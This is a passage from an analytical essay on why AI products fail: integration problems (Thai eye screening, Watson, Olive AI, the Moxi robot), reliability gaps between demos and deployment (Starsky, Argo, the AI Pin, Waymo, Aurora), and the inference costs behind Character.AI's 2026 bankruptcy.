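The software was still accurate in the clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The software detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the specialists who reread the images, and raised false alarms about as often. The clinics referred 32% of the patients, for unreadable images and poor eyesight as well as for disease.

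Specialists read every image a second time as a safety measure, even though the software was better than they were at finding dangerous cases. This was sensible in a trial and presumably left a doctor answerable for each decision, but it meant the software saved them no reading time.

Remote eye screening can create extra work even without AI. *Blind Spots in Telemedicine*, a study of American clinics that serve poorer patients, found that it often gave staff additional tasks. A startup selling an AI reader to such a clinic would also have to deal with the work of taking and sending the photographs.

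Google continued with the product. In 2024 it announced that it was working with three companies in India and Thailand, which aimed to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years once they had local approval. The Thai trial had begun nearly six years earlier, in December 2018. Google could pay for those years of work, but a startup with a runway of 20 months would have needed at least three more funding rounds, and its investors might have read about the rejected photographs before deciding whether to fund them.

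### Watson at MD Anderson

In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began a project with IBM to adapt Watson, the computer system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The Oncology Expert Advisor, as the new system was called, was supposed to suggest treatments and match patients to clinical trials. By September 2016 the centre had paid about $39 million to IBM and almost $23 million to the consultancy PwC, which was supposed to write a business plan. University of Texas auditors then examined the project (Ars Technica, 2017).

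Cancer doctors told the auditors that Watson had reached nearly 90% accuracy in a pilot on lung cancer. But the hospital had meanwhile changed its electronic records software, and the project's leaders had not connected Watson to the new version. Information on drugs and trials was also out of date. Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* explains that doctors therefore could not use Watson with current patient data. IBM ended its support in September 2016.

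Connecting Watson to the new records would have required programmers, money and help from the hospital's IT department. The auditors found that Lynda Chin, who led the project until 2015, had not put it through the department's approval process. Chin replied that it was a research project, that IT leaders had attended weekly meetings, and that the system was "a success technically" (Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*). She may be right about what the software could do, but doctors need current test results to choose a treatment, however the project is classified.

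The audit is better evidence about the project's management than about its medical performance. *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the audit's full title, which calls it a review of procurement procedures. The auditors repeated the 90% figure without testing it. IBM's similar project with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, led to a product that hospitals were starting to use in 2017. This suggests that MD Anderson's difficulties were partly its own, though a hospital can buy a product without its doctors finding it useful.

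### Olive AI

Olive AI tried to avoid the integration problem. Its founder, Sean Lane, had found that hospitals used many programs that did not exchange data, and he did not want to add another. IEEE Spectrum's *This Health Care AI Loves Terrible Software* (2018) describes how Olive's software used the existing screens as a clerk would. To check whether an insurer covered a patient, it could open a browser, log in to the insurer's website and type in the details.

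Olive used robotic process automation, which a hospital could adopt without replacing anything. By late 2018, Olive had 195 hospitals and healthcare companies as customers.

Software that depends on other companies' screens can stop working when those companies change them. Lane said in Becker's Hospital Review's *In 5 years, 30 percent of the healthcare workforce will be digital* that Olive's automation would not break if buttons moved. But Olive's *AI-Powered Digital Employee Prevents Automation Downtime for Hospitals* (2019) introduced a service to spot planned upgrades and changes to insurers' websites, which suggests that the automation did sometimes break. In it, an Olive executive said that downtime took away the money and hours hospitals had meant to save. Hospitals avoided a large integration project at the start, but somebody had to do the work in small pieces for as long as the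 software was in use.

Mistakes in American hospital billing were hard to trace. *A case study in today's revenue cycle dystopia* (Johnson, 2025) lists 11 steps in the process, from scheduling a visit to recording the payment. An error in an early step may surface only when the insurer refuses the claim, and a clerk then has to work backwards to find it.

The savings are also easy to overestimate. Suppose a bot handles 1,000 insurance checks a day, each of which took a clerk three minutes. The estimated saving is 50 hours a day. If the bot cannot complete 200 of the checks, and a clerk needs ten minutes to sort out each one, clerks spend about 33 hours on them. The real saving is about 17 hours, a third of the estimate. As with Kite's coding assistant, saving staff time does not by itself lower the wage bill.

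Olive's customers seem to have had a similar experience. Axios' *$4 billion health tech startup Olive overpromises and underdelivers* (2022), based on 16 interviews with current and former employees and health-technology executives, found that Olive relied on rough estimates and in many cases produced only a fraction of the savings it had promised. According to EMARKETER's *Olive's failures shouldn't challenge the promise of AI*, Olive tracked savings only when a client asked. Former employees may have had grievances, and 16 people cannot represent more than 900 hospitals. Still, a company with good figures on its customers' savings would normally publish them.

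Olive raised $902 million in total, including $400 million in July 2021 at a $4 billion valuation, and said that more than 900 hospitals had its software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Once high flying unicorn Olive AI sells two key businesses*. It had 1,400 employees in early 2022 and laid off 450 of them that July. On October 31, 2023, it announced that it had sold its remaining core businesses to two companies and would close.

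Sources also give explanations other than poor fit for Olive's closure. Lane told staff that fast growth and a "lack of focus" had strained the company. Olive had expanded into several other areas, including the analysis of surgery, and Rock Health's *Shaken and stirred* argues that it lost clients because it was stretched across them. Olive also could not service its debts, according to Lincoln International's *Olive AI has sold substantially all of its assets*. Ghose (2023), in *Inside Olive's Collapse*, adds that venture capital became scarce in 2022, which was also hospitals' worst financial year since the start of the pandemic.

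Hospitals had a bad year in 2022, which should have increased demand for a product that reliably saved them money. Olive's troubles that year are therefore more consistent with the reports of disappointing savings than with bad luck. Higher interest rates explain why investors stopped covering Olive's losses.

Ghose's account also shows how much human work the software required. Olive resold billing software from a smaller company, Etyon. Etyon's founder, Derek Foster, recalled that Etyon would send one person to a meeting and Olive would send seven. When Olive cut project managers and support staff for Etyon's software, Foster moved the clients to contracts directly with Etyon because he feared his product would seem worthless without those people.

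### What more capable agents change

Current AI agents can work out how to use an unfamiliar screen, which is close to what Lane promised in 2018. A moved button is much less likely to stop them. This removes some of the integration work Olive had to do, but a hospital still has to decide which records an agent may open and whose account it uses.

Checking for mistakes may use up part of the saving. When an old automation script could not find a button, it usually stopped and a clerk noticed, but an agent that misreads a redesigned page may fill in the wrong field and continue. There will be fewer failures, but somebody has to look for them. As the letter example shows, this can take as long when errors are rare as when they are common. Customers save most when an independent test can catch mistakes with little effort. For example, a program can confirm that a bill adds up much more easily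 than it can confirm that a patient needed the treatment.

Challapally and colleagues estimated in 2025 that general tools such as ChatGPT had far better adoption than tools built for a specific task, which is consistent with integration being a large obstacle. An employee can paste a document into a chatbot without involving the IT department, and can ignore a bad answer. But that employee is doing the integration by hand, one document at a time. General tools may also have spread further because they are cheap and useful for many things.

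Diligent Robotics built a robot called Moxi to carry supplies, medicines and blood samples around hospitals so that nurses could stay with their patients. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* followed its trial at MultiCare, a group of 13 hospitals in Washington state that had as many as 14 of the robots. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive-care nurse, said that Moxi got lost in corridors, had trouble with lifts and eventually needed a person to walk with it. Nurses stopped giving it blood samples because a late sample would be useless and they would have to draw the blood again.

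One of the hospitals dropped Moxi in July 2024 and another in August 2025, when managers told staff that use of the robots had not been "extensive". Serve Robotics, which makes delivery robots, bought Diligent in January 2026 for $29 million. Diligent had raised more than $100 million, so its investors must have lost most of their money unless the deal included something valuable beyond that price.

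The nurses also had reason to dislike Moxi because it arrived while they were asking for more staff in contract negotiations. Their union later published a mock obituary for it. Proof News asked 14 hospitals whether they still used the robot. Five said yes and the others did not reply, so MultiCare's experience may not be typical. Andrea Thomaz, Diligent's chief executive, said the early trials had helped the company improve how Moxi used lifts.

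### Poor fit or too little benefit

When a founder says that a product did not fit the workflow, sometimes the staff had no need for it. The founder's explanation is comfortable because it implies that the product was good. Westenberger and colleagues interviewed six people about failed AI projects, and one of them, the founder of a software company, said that most uses of AI "do not provide any value".

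The hospital robot Moxi may not have fit the way nurses worked. Lapkin's hospital already had pneumatic tubes that moved small items between floors, and she asked why it needed a robot as well. Thomaz answered that Moxi could carry bulkier loads and make several stops. Those abilities matter only if nurses often need them. One nurse said they used Moxi to send candy to other floors more than for anything else.

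Serve expects to bring in $200,000 to $400,000 a year from each hospital that uses its robots. For $300,000, a hospital could instead employ two people at $150,000 each, including benefits. They could carry supplies, use the lifts and notice a patient in trouble on the way.

Similarly, MD Anderson might not have needed Watson even if the system had been connected to the new records. If Watson's 90% accuracy meant that it agreed with the hospital's doctors nine times out of ten, it would mostly have told leading cancer specialists what they already thought. A hospital without such specialists might have gained more from it.

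One way to separate the two explanations is to estimate what a product would save if everything around it worked. With perfect photographs and fast connections, the Thai clinics could cut a wait of weeks to minutes, which is a good reason to keep fixing the problems. A Moxi that never got lost would still compete with the tubes for small items and with hospital porters for large ones. The letter-writing tool falls between these two cases. If its checking time were halved, it would save a minute and a half per letter instead of losing a minute, and a hospital might reasonably decide that this didn't justify another contract.

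Olive is harder to judge, because few of its customers seem to have measured what they saved. Waystar, a larger billing company, bought two of its businesses, and Humata Health, a new company led by Olive's former president, bought its business handling insurers' approvals. The buyers evidently thought the products were worth buying. But Olive had built up its approvals business by buying another company, Verata Health, so the sale is little evidence of whether the original bot was useful.

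## Demonstrations that did not become dependable products

Some AI products fail too often to satisfy even people who want them and have a use for them. A flawless demonstration in a meeting shows a buyer or investor that the product can do the job, but a customer who will rely on it every day needs to know how often it fails.

### What a demonstration leaves out

The company giving a demonstration usually chooses the input. A startup selling a program that reads invoices will demonstrate it on clean, printed invoices it has read before. Customers will also have handwritten invoices, invoices photographed at an angle and a few in another language, which the program may misread. Poor photographs caused the same problem for Google's eye-screening software in Thailand.

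A small sample of inputs, even a fair one, will usually miss rare cases. Suppose a delivery robot meets something it can't handle on one trip in 500. Someone who watches ten trips has a 98% chance of seeing no problem, but a company that makes 1,000 deliveries a day will have about two problems every day.

A demonstration may also depend on a person working out of sight. Some companies have passed off human work as automation, but even a company that is open about its human helpers can mislead people about its costs. If each robot needs its own remote operator all day, the customer still has to pay for a worker as well as the robot.

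Demonstrations also tend to be short, which gives errors little time to accumulate.

### Twenty steps at 98%

Suppose an AI agent books business trips. Each booking takes 20 steps, such as finding a flight and entering the traveller's name, and one mistake ruins it. The agent gets each step right 98% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the chance of a correct booking is:

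0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, or 67%

An agent that is nearly always right at each step therefore gets one booking in three wrong. The table shows the chance of finishing without a mistake for other levels of accuracy and numbers of steps.

| Accuracy at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

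A startup could demonstrate this agent on a simple five-step booking, which it would complete nine times out of ten. The startup could also film three attempts at the full booking, with a 96% chance that at least one would succeed, and show the best one.

Real mistakes are often not independent, because several can have the same cause. At one extreme, the agent gets every step wrong for the 2% of travellers who have two surnames and every step right for everyone else. Each step is still right 98% of the time, but 98% of bookings succeed. At the other extreme, no booking contains more than one mistake, so each of the 20 steps spoils a different 2% of bookings, and only 60% succeed. A step accuracy of 98% is therefore consistent with any success rate from 60% to 98%.

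Clustered mistakes raise the overall success rate, but they are worse for the people they affect. When mistakes are independent, a traveller whose booking fails has a 67% chance of success on the next try, whereas if the mistakes cluster on travellers with two surnames, those travellers would fail every time.

The calculation also assumes that the agent never corrects its mistakes. If it corrected half of them, its error rate would fall to 1% a step, and 82% of the bookings would succeed.

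### Starsky Robotics

Starsky Robotics built trucks that drove themselves on highways, and remote human drivers took over on the local roads at each end. In June 2019 it ran a truck with nobody on board along eight or nine miles of public highway in Florida. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, told Park, an editor at a trucking magazine, that no company had done this before. He said it would probably have taken another couple of years to drive the same stretch all day, every day.

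He said the truck would beat a human driver every time on an empty test track. Real roads are harder because they have construction sites and merging traffic, and the truck has to predict what other people will do, such as whether an approaching car will slow down to let it turn.

Starsky measured its progress by counting trips in a row in which the safety driver never had to do anything. Statisticians have a simple rule for such counts. After a long run without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than:

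3 ÷ number of trips without a failure

A hundred perfect trips are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%. It takes about 3,000 perfect trips to show that the rate is below one in 1,000, and the result only applies to future trips that resemble the ones in the test. A customer could apply the same rule to the invoice reader. If it read 300 of the customer's own invoices, picked at random, without a mistake, its error rate on that customer's invoices would probably be below 1%.

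Seltz-Axmacher put the chance of a fatal accident on the unmanned run at one in a million. Showing that by counting trips would take about 3 million trips. Starsky had three trucks, according to Gizmodo, so at one trip per truck per day it would have needed more than 2,700 years. Engineers instead have to support such a figure by studying what could go wrong and how the truck would respond, and most investors cannot check that work. FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky's failure* quotes Seltz-Axmacher on this problem as saying "Investors expect founders to lie to them". He wrote that investors preferred rivals whose trucks could sometimes change lanes by themselves, although going from "sometimes working" to statistically reliable was 10 to 1,000 times more work.

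He also thought that progress in machine learning was slowing along an S-curve, which rises quickly and then flattens, while the cost of each further improvement kept growing (Crowe, 2020, *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown*). One reason is that a better model makes mistakes only in rarer situations, and examples of those are harder to find. To collect 100 examples of something that happens every 1,000 miles, a company has to drive about 100,000 miles. If it happens every 100,000 miles, the distance rises to 10 million miles.

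Starsky raised about $21 million in all. A further $20 million round fell apart in November 2019, and the company closed the following March. Seltz-Axmacher mainly blamed timing, but he also thought investors disliked Starsky's plan to operate the trucks itself, because carrying freight has lower profit margins than selling software.

Investors had other reasons to be cautious. Starsky's automation depended on skilled people. The Hustle's *The road to autonomous trucking is paved with more diesel mechanics* reports that only career truckers could complete the remote-driving tests safely. Starsky also had to expand its larger fleet of ordinary trucks six months before adding self-driving ones. Mike Ramsey, an analyst at Gartner, doubted that remote driving would suit long-haul trucks, because a delayed signal could be dangerous (Transport Topics' *Starsky Robotics Founder Discusses Future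 of Autonomous Trucking*).

More money might not have saved Starsky. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that TuSimple, a rival that had raised about $298 million by then, later retreated from the United States, and that the share price of another rival, Embark, crashed before a buyer took the company over. Investors may have undervalued Starsky's safety work and still been right that driverless trucks were a poor investment in 2020.

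### Argo AI

Argo AI had far more money and was well past its first demonstrations. According to Quartz, Ford committed $1 billion in 2017 and Volkswagen committed $2.6 billion. By 2022 Argo had about 2,000 employees, and its cars were carrying Lyft passengers and Walmart groceries in Miami and Austin. That October both carmakers ended their funding, and Argo closed.

*Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI's shutdown* (Wessling, 2022) reports the reasons Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, gave investors for closing Argo AI. Argo was working on Level 4 autonomy, in which a car needs no human driver within a defined area or set of conditions. Farley said the industry had invested more than $100 billion in this and nobody had "defined a profitable business model at scale". He called for cheaper and more reliable sensors, software that could run on an electric car's limited computing power, and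 neural networks that drove more safely than people in complicated cities.

Only the last of these is about whether the car drives well enough, while the others are largely about the cost of getting it to. A car can be dependable and still lose money on every ride if its sensors are too expensive.

Ford also had other uses for the money. The shift to electric vehicles was straining carmakers' budgets (Lienert and White, 2022). Ford moved its spending to driver-assistance systems, which it could sell sooner because a human stays responsible for most of the driving. According to AutoInformed, Argo's failure to attract new investors forced Ford to make this change. Ford took a $2.7 billion accounting charge on its investment in Argo, which led to a net loss of $827 million for the quarter.

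Farley said that profitable driverless cars were "a long way off" and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. A carmaker can wait and buy it from someone else later, but Argo had no other product to bring in revenue in the meantime.

### Humane's AI Pin

Humane ended service for its AI Pin about 15 months after launching it. The company introduced the device in November 2023 as a replacement for the smartphone. Wearers attached it to their clothes and spoke to it, and a small laser projected text onto their hand. It cost $699 plus $24 a month, according to ITdaily's *HP acquires ‘AI Pin’ technology from Humane for $116 million*, so the first year cost $987.

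TechPowerUp reports that Humane's Pin was so slow and awkward that the simplest tasks became a chore, and that nearly every reviewer criticised it. InternetUA mentions a risk of battery fires. Humane later cut the price to $499. In February 2025, nine months after the first Pins shipped, it announced that it was closing and selling most of its assets to HP (Lazzaro (2025)).

HP paid $116 million for Humane's software, its patents and most of its staff, but did not buy the Pin (Bloomberg Law's *HP to Acquire AI Startup Humane’s Assets for $116 Million* (2025)). Investors had put in more than $230 million, so they could recover about half at most. Customers got ten days' notice before the Pins lost their connection to Humane's servers on February 28 and could no longer make calls, send messages or answer questions (Techedt's *Humane’s AI Pin discontinued as HP acquires startup for US$116M*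 (2025)).

A replacement for the smartphone has to be about as dependable as a smartphone. If someone asks the Pin to do 20 things a day and it gets 95% of them right, it will fail about once a day, and each time the wearer will want the phone it was supposed to replace. A wearer who has to carry a phone anyway has little reason to keep paying $24 a month for the Pin.

Greater reliability might not have saved the Ai Pin. SiliconANGLE's *HP to acquire assets from ‘Ai Pin’ maker Humane in $116M deal* (2025) points out that most smartphones could already do everything the Pin did. Faster and more accurate models would have improved phone apps as much as the Pin. Unlike Starsky, which was trying to solve a driver shortage that trucking companies complained about, Humane had not found a problem its customers needed a new device to solve.

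### What Waymo and Aurora achieved

In about 2014, Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, could give a passenger a flawless drive around Palo Alto. Turning such drives into a large service took roughly another decade. By mid-November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). The service covers 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

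Seltz-Axmacher predicted in 2020 that self-driving technology would probably stall at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over. Waymo has proved that prediction wrong for city streets.

Rare cases still cause trouble at Waymo's scale, where something that happens on one ride in a million comes up about every two weeks. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

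Farley's question about profit also remains open. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger. Fares from each mile with a passenger therefore have to cover the cost of almost two miles of driving.

Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. Aurora launched a commercial service in May 2025, five years after Starsky closed. Within weeks, a truck maker that supplied its vehicles had Aurora put observers back in the cabs, but Aurora has since introduced another manufacturer's trucks, which run with no one behind the wheel. By the end of June 2026, its system had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles, and the company operated ten routes (Aurora (2026)). Aurora attributes no collisions to its system, but by the rule above, a clean record over that distance is consistent with as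 many as one collision every 147,000 miles. Waymo covers 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so on an average day it drives more than 440,000 miles.

Aurora lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). That is nearly $21 million a week, about as much as Starsky raised in total. Aurora was operating 25 trucks in July and expected to have around 200 by the end of the year.

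### Not ready for whom?

People often say that companies like Starsky and Argo closed because the technology was not ready. That was true when they closed, since neither could yet run a large driverless service. But the goal was achievable, and Waymo reached it. Argo could not reach it in the time that Ford and Volkswagen were willing to pay for. Starsky would have needed five more years of funding just to last until Aurora's launch.

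Money and time did not guarantee success either. Waymo and Uber started and then abandoned self-driving trucks, according to Paxton. General Motors kept funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, after Ford gave up on Argo, but stopped in December 2024. Waymo's success with robotaxis shows that one very well-funded company could build the product, but not that Argo would have done so with the same money.

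A company with less money can sometimes limit its product to conditions the technology can already handle. Seltz-Axmacher planned to run driverless trucks only in suitable weather and traffic, much as a company chooses the conditions for a demonstration. A typical long-haul truck drives for only about eight hours a day, so he thought a driverless one could spend 10 to 15 hours parked at rest stops, waiting for rain or rush hour to pass. Another company, Kodiak, moved from interstate highways to hauling sand for oil and gas drilling in more controlled surroundings, which Paxton describes as a good business with about 35 trucks in 2025.

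### What has become feasible since 2025

Products can go from useless to useful quickly when error rates fall. If the travel agent's error rate dropped from 2% to 0.2% per step, its success rate on 20-step bookings would rise from 67% to 96%, and it would complete 200-step tasks 67% of the time. A product that failed in early 2025 because its model failed halfway through long tasks may therefore work with a current model, with no other changes.

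Software has benefited most visibly. AI agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the technical obstacle that Kite's founder described is largely gone. Programmers can also test an agent's code and discard it if it fails, so the agent does not have to be right the first time.

A truck cannot undo a wrong turn into traffic. The Robot Report makes a similar point about robot arms, which have mechanical end stops to keep joints from moving too far. A model may be right 99.99% of the time, but the arm still needs the stops because a bad command in the remaining 0.01% could break the machine or injure someone. Better models will make such failures rarer, but companies that build physical products will still have to pay for protection against them.

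Some recent progress in driverless trucks has come from equipment rather than better models. Aurora designed its second-generation hardware to last a million miles and expects it to cost half as much as the first. It also had to develop roadside warning lights that a truck can use without a driver, because the law requires a broken-down truck to warn other traffic, which a driver would normally do by getting out and setting up flares.

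## Costs per use and the next funding round

A popular, dependable product can still cost more to run than it earns. Once a company has written a calendar app, one more user might cost it a few cents a month. With an AI app, every request adds to the company's computing bill, and this added expense is called the inference cost.

### Free, paying and heavy users

Unit economics are the revenue and direct cost of serving one customer. For an AI app with a monthly subscription, a simple version is:

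monthly surplus per user = revenue − (requests × cost per request) − support − human review

Human review means paying people to check the model's answers or look into harmful conversations. Suppose a startup has an app with 100,000 users, charges $10 a month for the full version and pays half a cent per request.

| | Free users | Ordinary subscribers | Heavy subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 95,000 | 4,500 | 500 |
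| Requests per user | 40 | 400 | 6,000 |
| Revenue per user | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Computing per user | $0.20 | $2 | $30 |
| Support and review per user | $0.05 | $1 | $1 |
| Surplus per user | −$0.25 | $7 | −$21 |
| Surplus from the whole group | −$23,750 | $31,500 | −$10,500 |

The app loses $2,750 a month before paying any salaries. Its 500 heaviest subscribers use up a third of the surplus from the ordinary ones, and the free users cost more than the $21,000 that remains. If every group doubled in size, the loss would double too.

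The company could limit subscribers to 1,500 requests a month. Each heavy subscriber would then bring in a surplus of $1.50, and the app would make $8,500 a month. Even if all 500 heavy subscribers left, it would make $7,750. But heavy users are often the ones who recommend a product, so a startup that needs to show investors fast growth may put off a limit for as long as it can.

### Why cheaper models may not shrink the bill

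Model makers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. An app's bill is therefore:

bill = tasks × tokens per task × price per token

Suppose a startup's chatbot uses 2,000 tokens per answer, at $10 per million tokens. Each answer costs 2 cents. The price then falls by 90%, to $1 per million, and the startup replaces the chatbot with an agent that reads files, tries several approaches and checks its own work. If the agent uses 200,000 tokens per task, each task costs 20 cents, ten times as much as a chatbot answer did before the price fell. The agent may be worth far more to the customer, but that helps the startup only if it can charge more.

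Long conversations also raise costs, because a chatbot normally has to process the earlier messages each time it replies. A conversation of 100 messages of 100 tokens each is 10,000 tokens long, but if the model reads everything so far at every message, it processes about 505,000 tokens in total. Companies can reduce this by storing some of the earlier computation or by dropping old messages, though users notice when a chatbot forgets what they told it.

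A startup may not keep the savings from cheaper models, because its competitors pay the lower price too, and one of them can cut its subscription price or offer more free use.

### Gross margins

Investors usually summarise these costs as a gross margin:

gross margin = (revenue − direct cost of serving customers) ÷ revenue

Established software companies often have gross margins of 70 to 80%. *The State of AI 2025*, by the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners, reports lower margins among young AI companies. The fastest-growing group averaged about 25%, and a second, slower-growing group averaged about 60%. Bessemer invests in such companies and picked successful ones for the report, so the typical AI startup may have lower margins.

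A startup with a low margin needs far more revenue to pay the same staff. To cover a payroll of $6 million, a company needs revenue of $7.5 million a year at a margin of 80%, but $24 million at a margin of 25%.

Margins are also hard to compare because companies can account for free users in different ways. The app in the example has monthly revenue of $50,000 and direct costs of $52,750, a gross margin of −5.5%. If its accountants count the cost of serving free users as marketing, on the grounds that some will subscribe later, the margin becomes 42%. An investor who sees only the second figure could easily think the app was healthy.

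### Character.AI's income and computing bill

Character.AI's bankruptcy has made some of these figures public. Its app lets people chat with AI characters, many based on fictional figures or celebrities. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court a sworn declaration the next day.

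The revenue figures below come from Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026), which takes them from the declaration. The computing costs come from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relies on reporting by the news site 404 Media.

| Period | Average computing cost per month | Revenue per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $0.6 million from subscriptions in January |
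| 2025 | $10 million | $0.5 million from advertising in July, its first full month |
| January to August 2026 | $7.0 million | $5.3 million in August: $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising |

The company had halved its computing bill in two years by renting cheaper chips and adapting models that other companies had released, instead of developing its own. Its revenue reached a record high in August 2026, but it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

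Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on the app. If all of them did so every day, they used it for 720 million hours a month. At that rate, an hour of conversation cost about one cent in computing and brought in about three-quarters of a cent. Both figures were probably higher, since many monthly users presumably didn't visit every day, but the company would still have been losing money on computing alone.

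Few of these users paid. A subscription costs $9.99 a month, according to a complaint by the Pennsylvania Department of State. At that price, $2.8 million a month would come from about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of users. Covering the company's full costs without more advertising would have taken roughly 1.1 million subscribers, more than 9% of users, even if serving the extra subscribers had added no costs.

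### Costs, lawsuits and the loss of the founders

In Character.AI's public explanation for its bankruptcy, Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). He also wrote in his declaration that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times".

In early 2026, Character.AI settled several of the lawsuits brought by families of teenagers who had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using its app. Kentucky sued the company that January. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the suit the first of its kind by a state. The company had already begun blocking open-ended chats for users under 18 in October 2025.

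Legal costs alone cannot explain the losses. In the first eight months of 2026, Character.AI spent an average of $7.0 million a month on computing and $2.5 million on staff. If August was typical, that leaves roughly $4 million to $5 million a month for everything else, including lawyers, marketing and rent. The table shows what the August loss would have been if parts of the business had gone better.

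| Change | Monthly result |
|---|---|
| None | Loss of $8 million to $9 million |
| Twice the subscription revenue, at no extra cost | Loss of $5.2 million to $6.2 million |
| Half the computing cost | Loss of $4.5 million to $5.5 million |
| No costs except computing and staff | Loss of $4.2 million |
| All three changes | Surplus of $2.1 million |

Removing all legal, marketing and rent costs would have cut the loss by only about half. Any two of the changes would still have left a loss. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* that insurers also reimbursed the company for some of the settlements. Its own legal costs were therefore lower than the size of the settlements might suggest.

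Lawsuits did more damage by driving away investors and buyers who might have covered the losses. In 2025 Character.AI's executives talked to investors about raising a few hundred million dollars at a valuation above $1 billion, and also discussed a sale, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Neither happened. Before the bankruptcy, the company's bankers approached 28 potential buyers and got one offer, which was unusable (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). The bankers blamed the litigation and regulation. But they had failed to sell the company, which gave them a reason to blame outside causes, and a business losing $8 million a month would be hard to sell even without lawsuits.

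The third possible cause is the departure of the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. In August 2024 Google rehired both and licensed Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal (Fortune, 2026). About 30 of the company's 130 employees went with them, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Character.AI then stopped developing its own models. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, said that training the most advanced models had become too expensive, and that the Google deal had left the company enough money for 18 months (Capital Brief).

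Character.AI's computing costs peaked in 2024, when the founders were in charge for most of the year, and fell after they left, so their departure did not create the cost problem. Huang, a reporter at *The Information*, had also described larger rivals moving into the company's market and eroding its early lead. But the founders could probably have raised money more easily than their successors. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and investors often make exceptions for founders with that kind of résumé. Monthly users also fell, from 20 million around the time of the deal to 12 million, though the restrictions on minors may account for much of the drop.

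The deal also changed who would lose money in the bankruptcy. Character.AI had raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion. Google's payment bought out the investors at $88 a share, about two and a half times what the shares had cost in that round. Ownership then passed to the employees, who also received a one-off payment, according to EM360Tech. Character.AI appears on lists of failed startups although its venture investors made a large profit. The buyout also left the company without existing investors who had money at stake, and they are often the only people willing to fund a struggling company for a few more months.

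Character.AI seems to have needed outside money mainly because its computing costs were high and its revenue per user was low, and the lawsuits seem to be a large part of why nobody provided it. Adams is a better witness on this than most founders because he did not build the product and also works for the firm advising Character.AI on its finances. He had to persuade a judge that bankruptcy was necessary, but he made his statement under oath, and his figures count against the company's business as well as its critics.

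### How the sale ended

When it filed, Character.AI had $59.4 million in the bank, enough for about seven more months at the rate it was losing money. Most startups that close have far less. By the time of the filing, 66 of its 86 employees had accepted jobs at Disney, which had also offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. Other staff had quit earlier because they doubted the company would survive.

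The app looked likely to close until bidders appeared. A new company called Smirks and Pangs opened the bidding at $10 million. The judge made Character.AI reveal that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind Smirks and Pangs (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

Character.ai announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the bankruptcy auction for its app and ongoing business with a bid worth more than $32 million. The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Immersive Holdings is the backup bidder. Disney gets its licence for $20 million.

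The two sales total a little over $52 million, about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation. Still, the app drew at least two serious bidders weeks after 28 potential buyers had produced no usable offer. One likely reason is that a bankruptcy court can sell assets free of most earlier claims, so a buyer doesn't have to take on the old lawsuits. This supports the bankers' explanation, though the new owner will still have to pay for the computing.

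The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete it around December 31. Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., have opposed the sale of users' data (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Character.AI says that adult users will keep their accounts and chat histories, and that minors' accounts will not go to the buyer.

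### Sora

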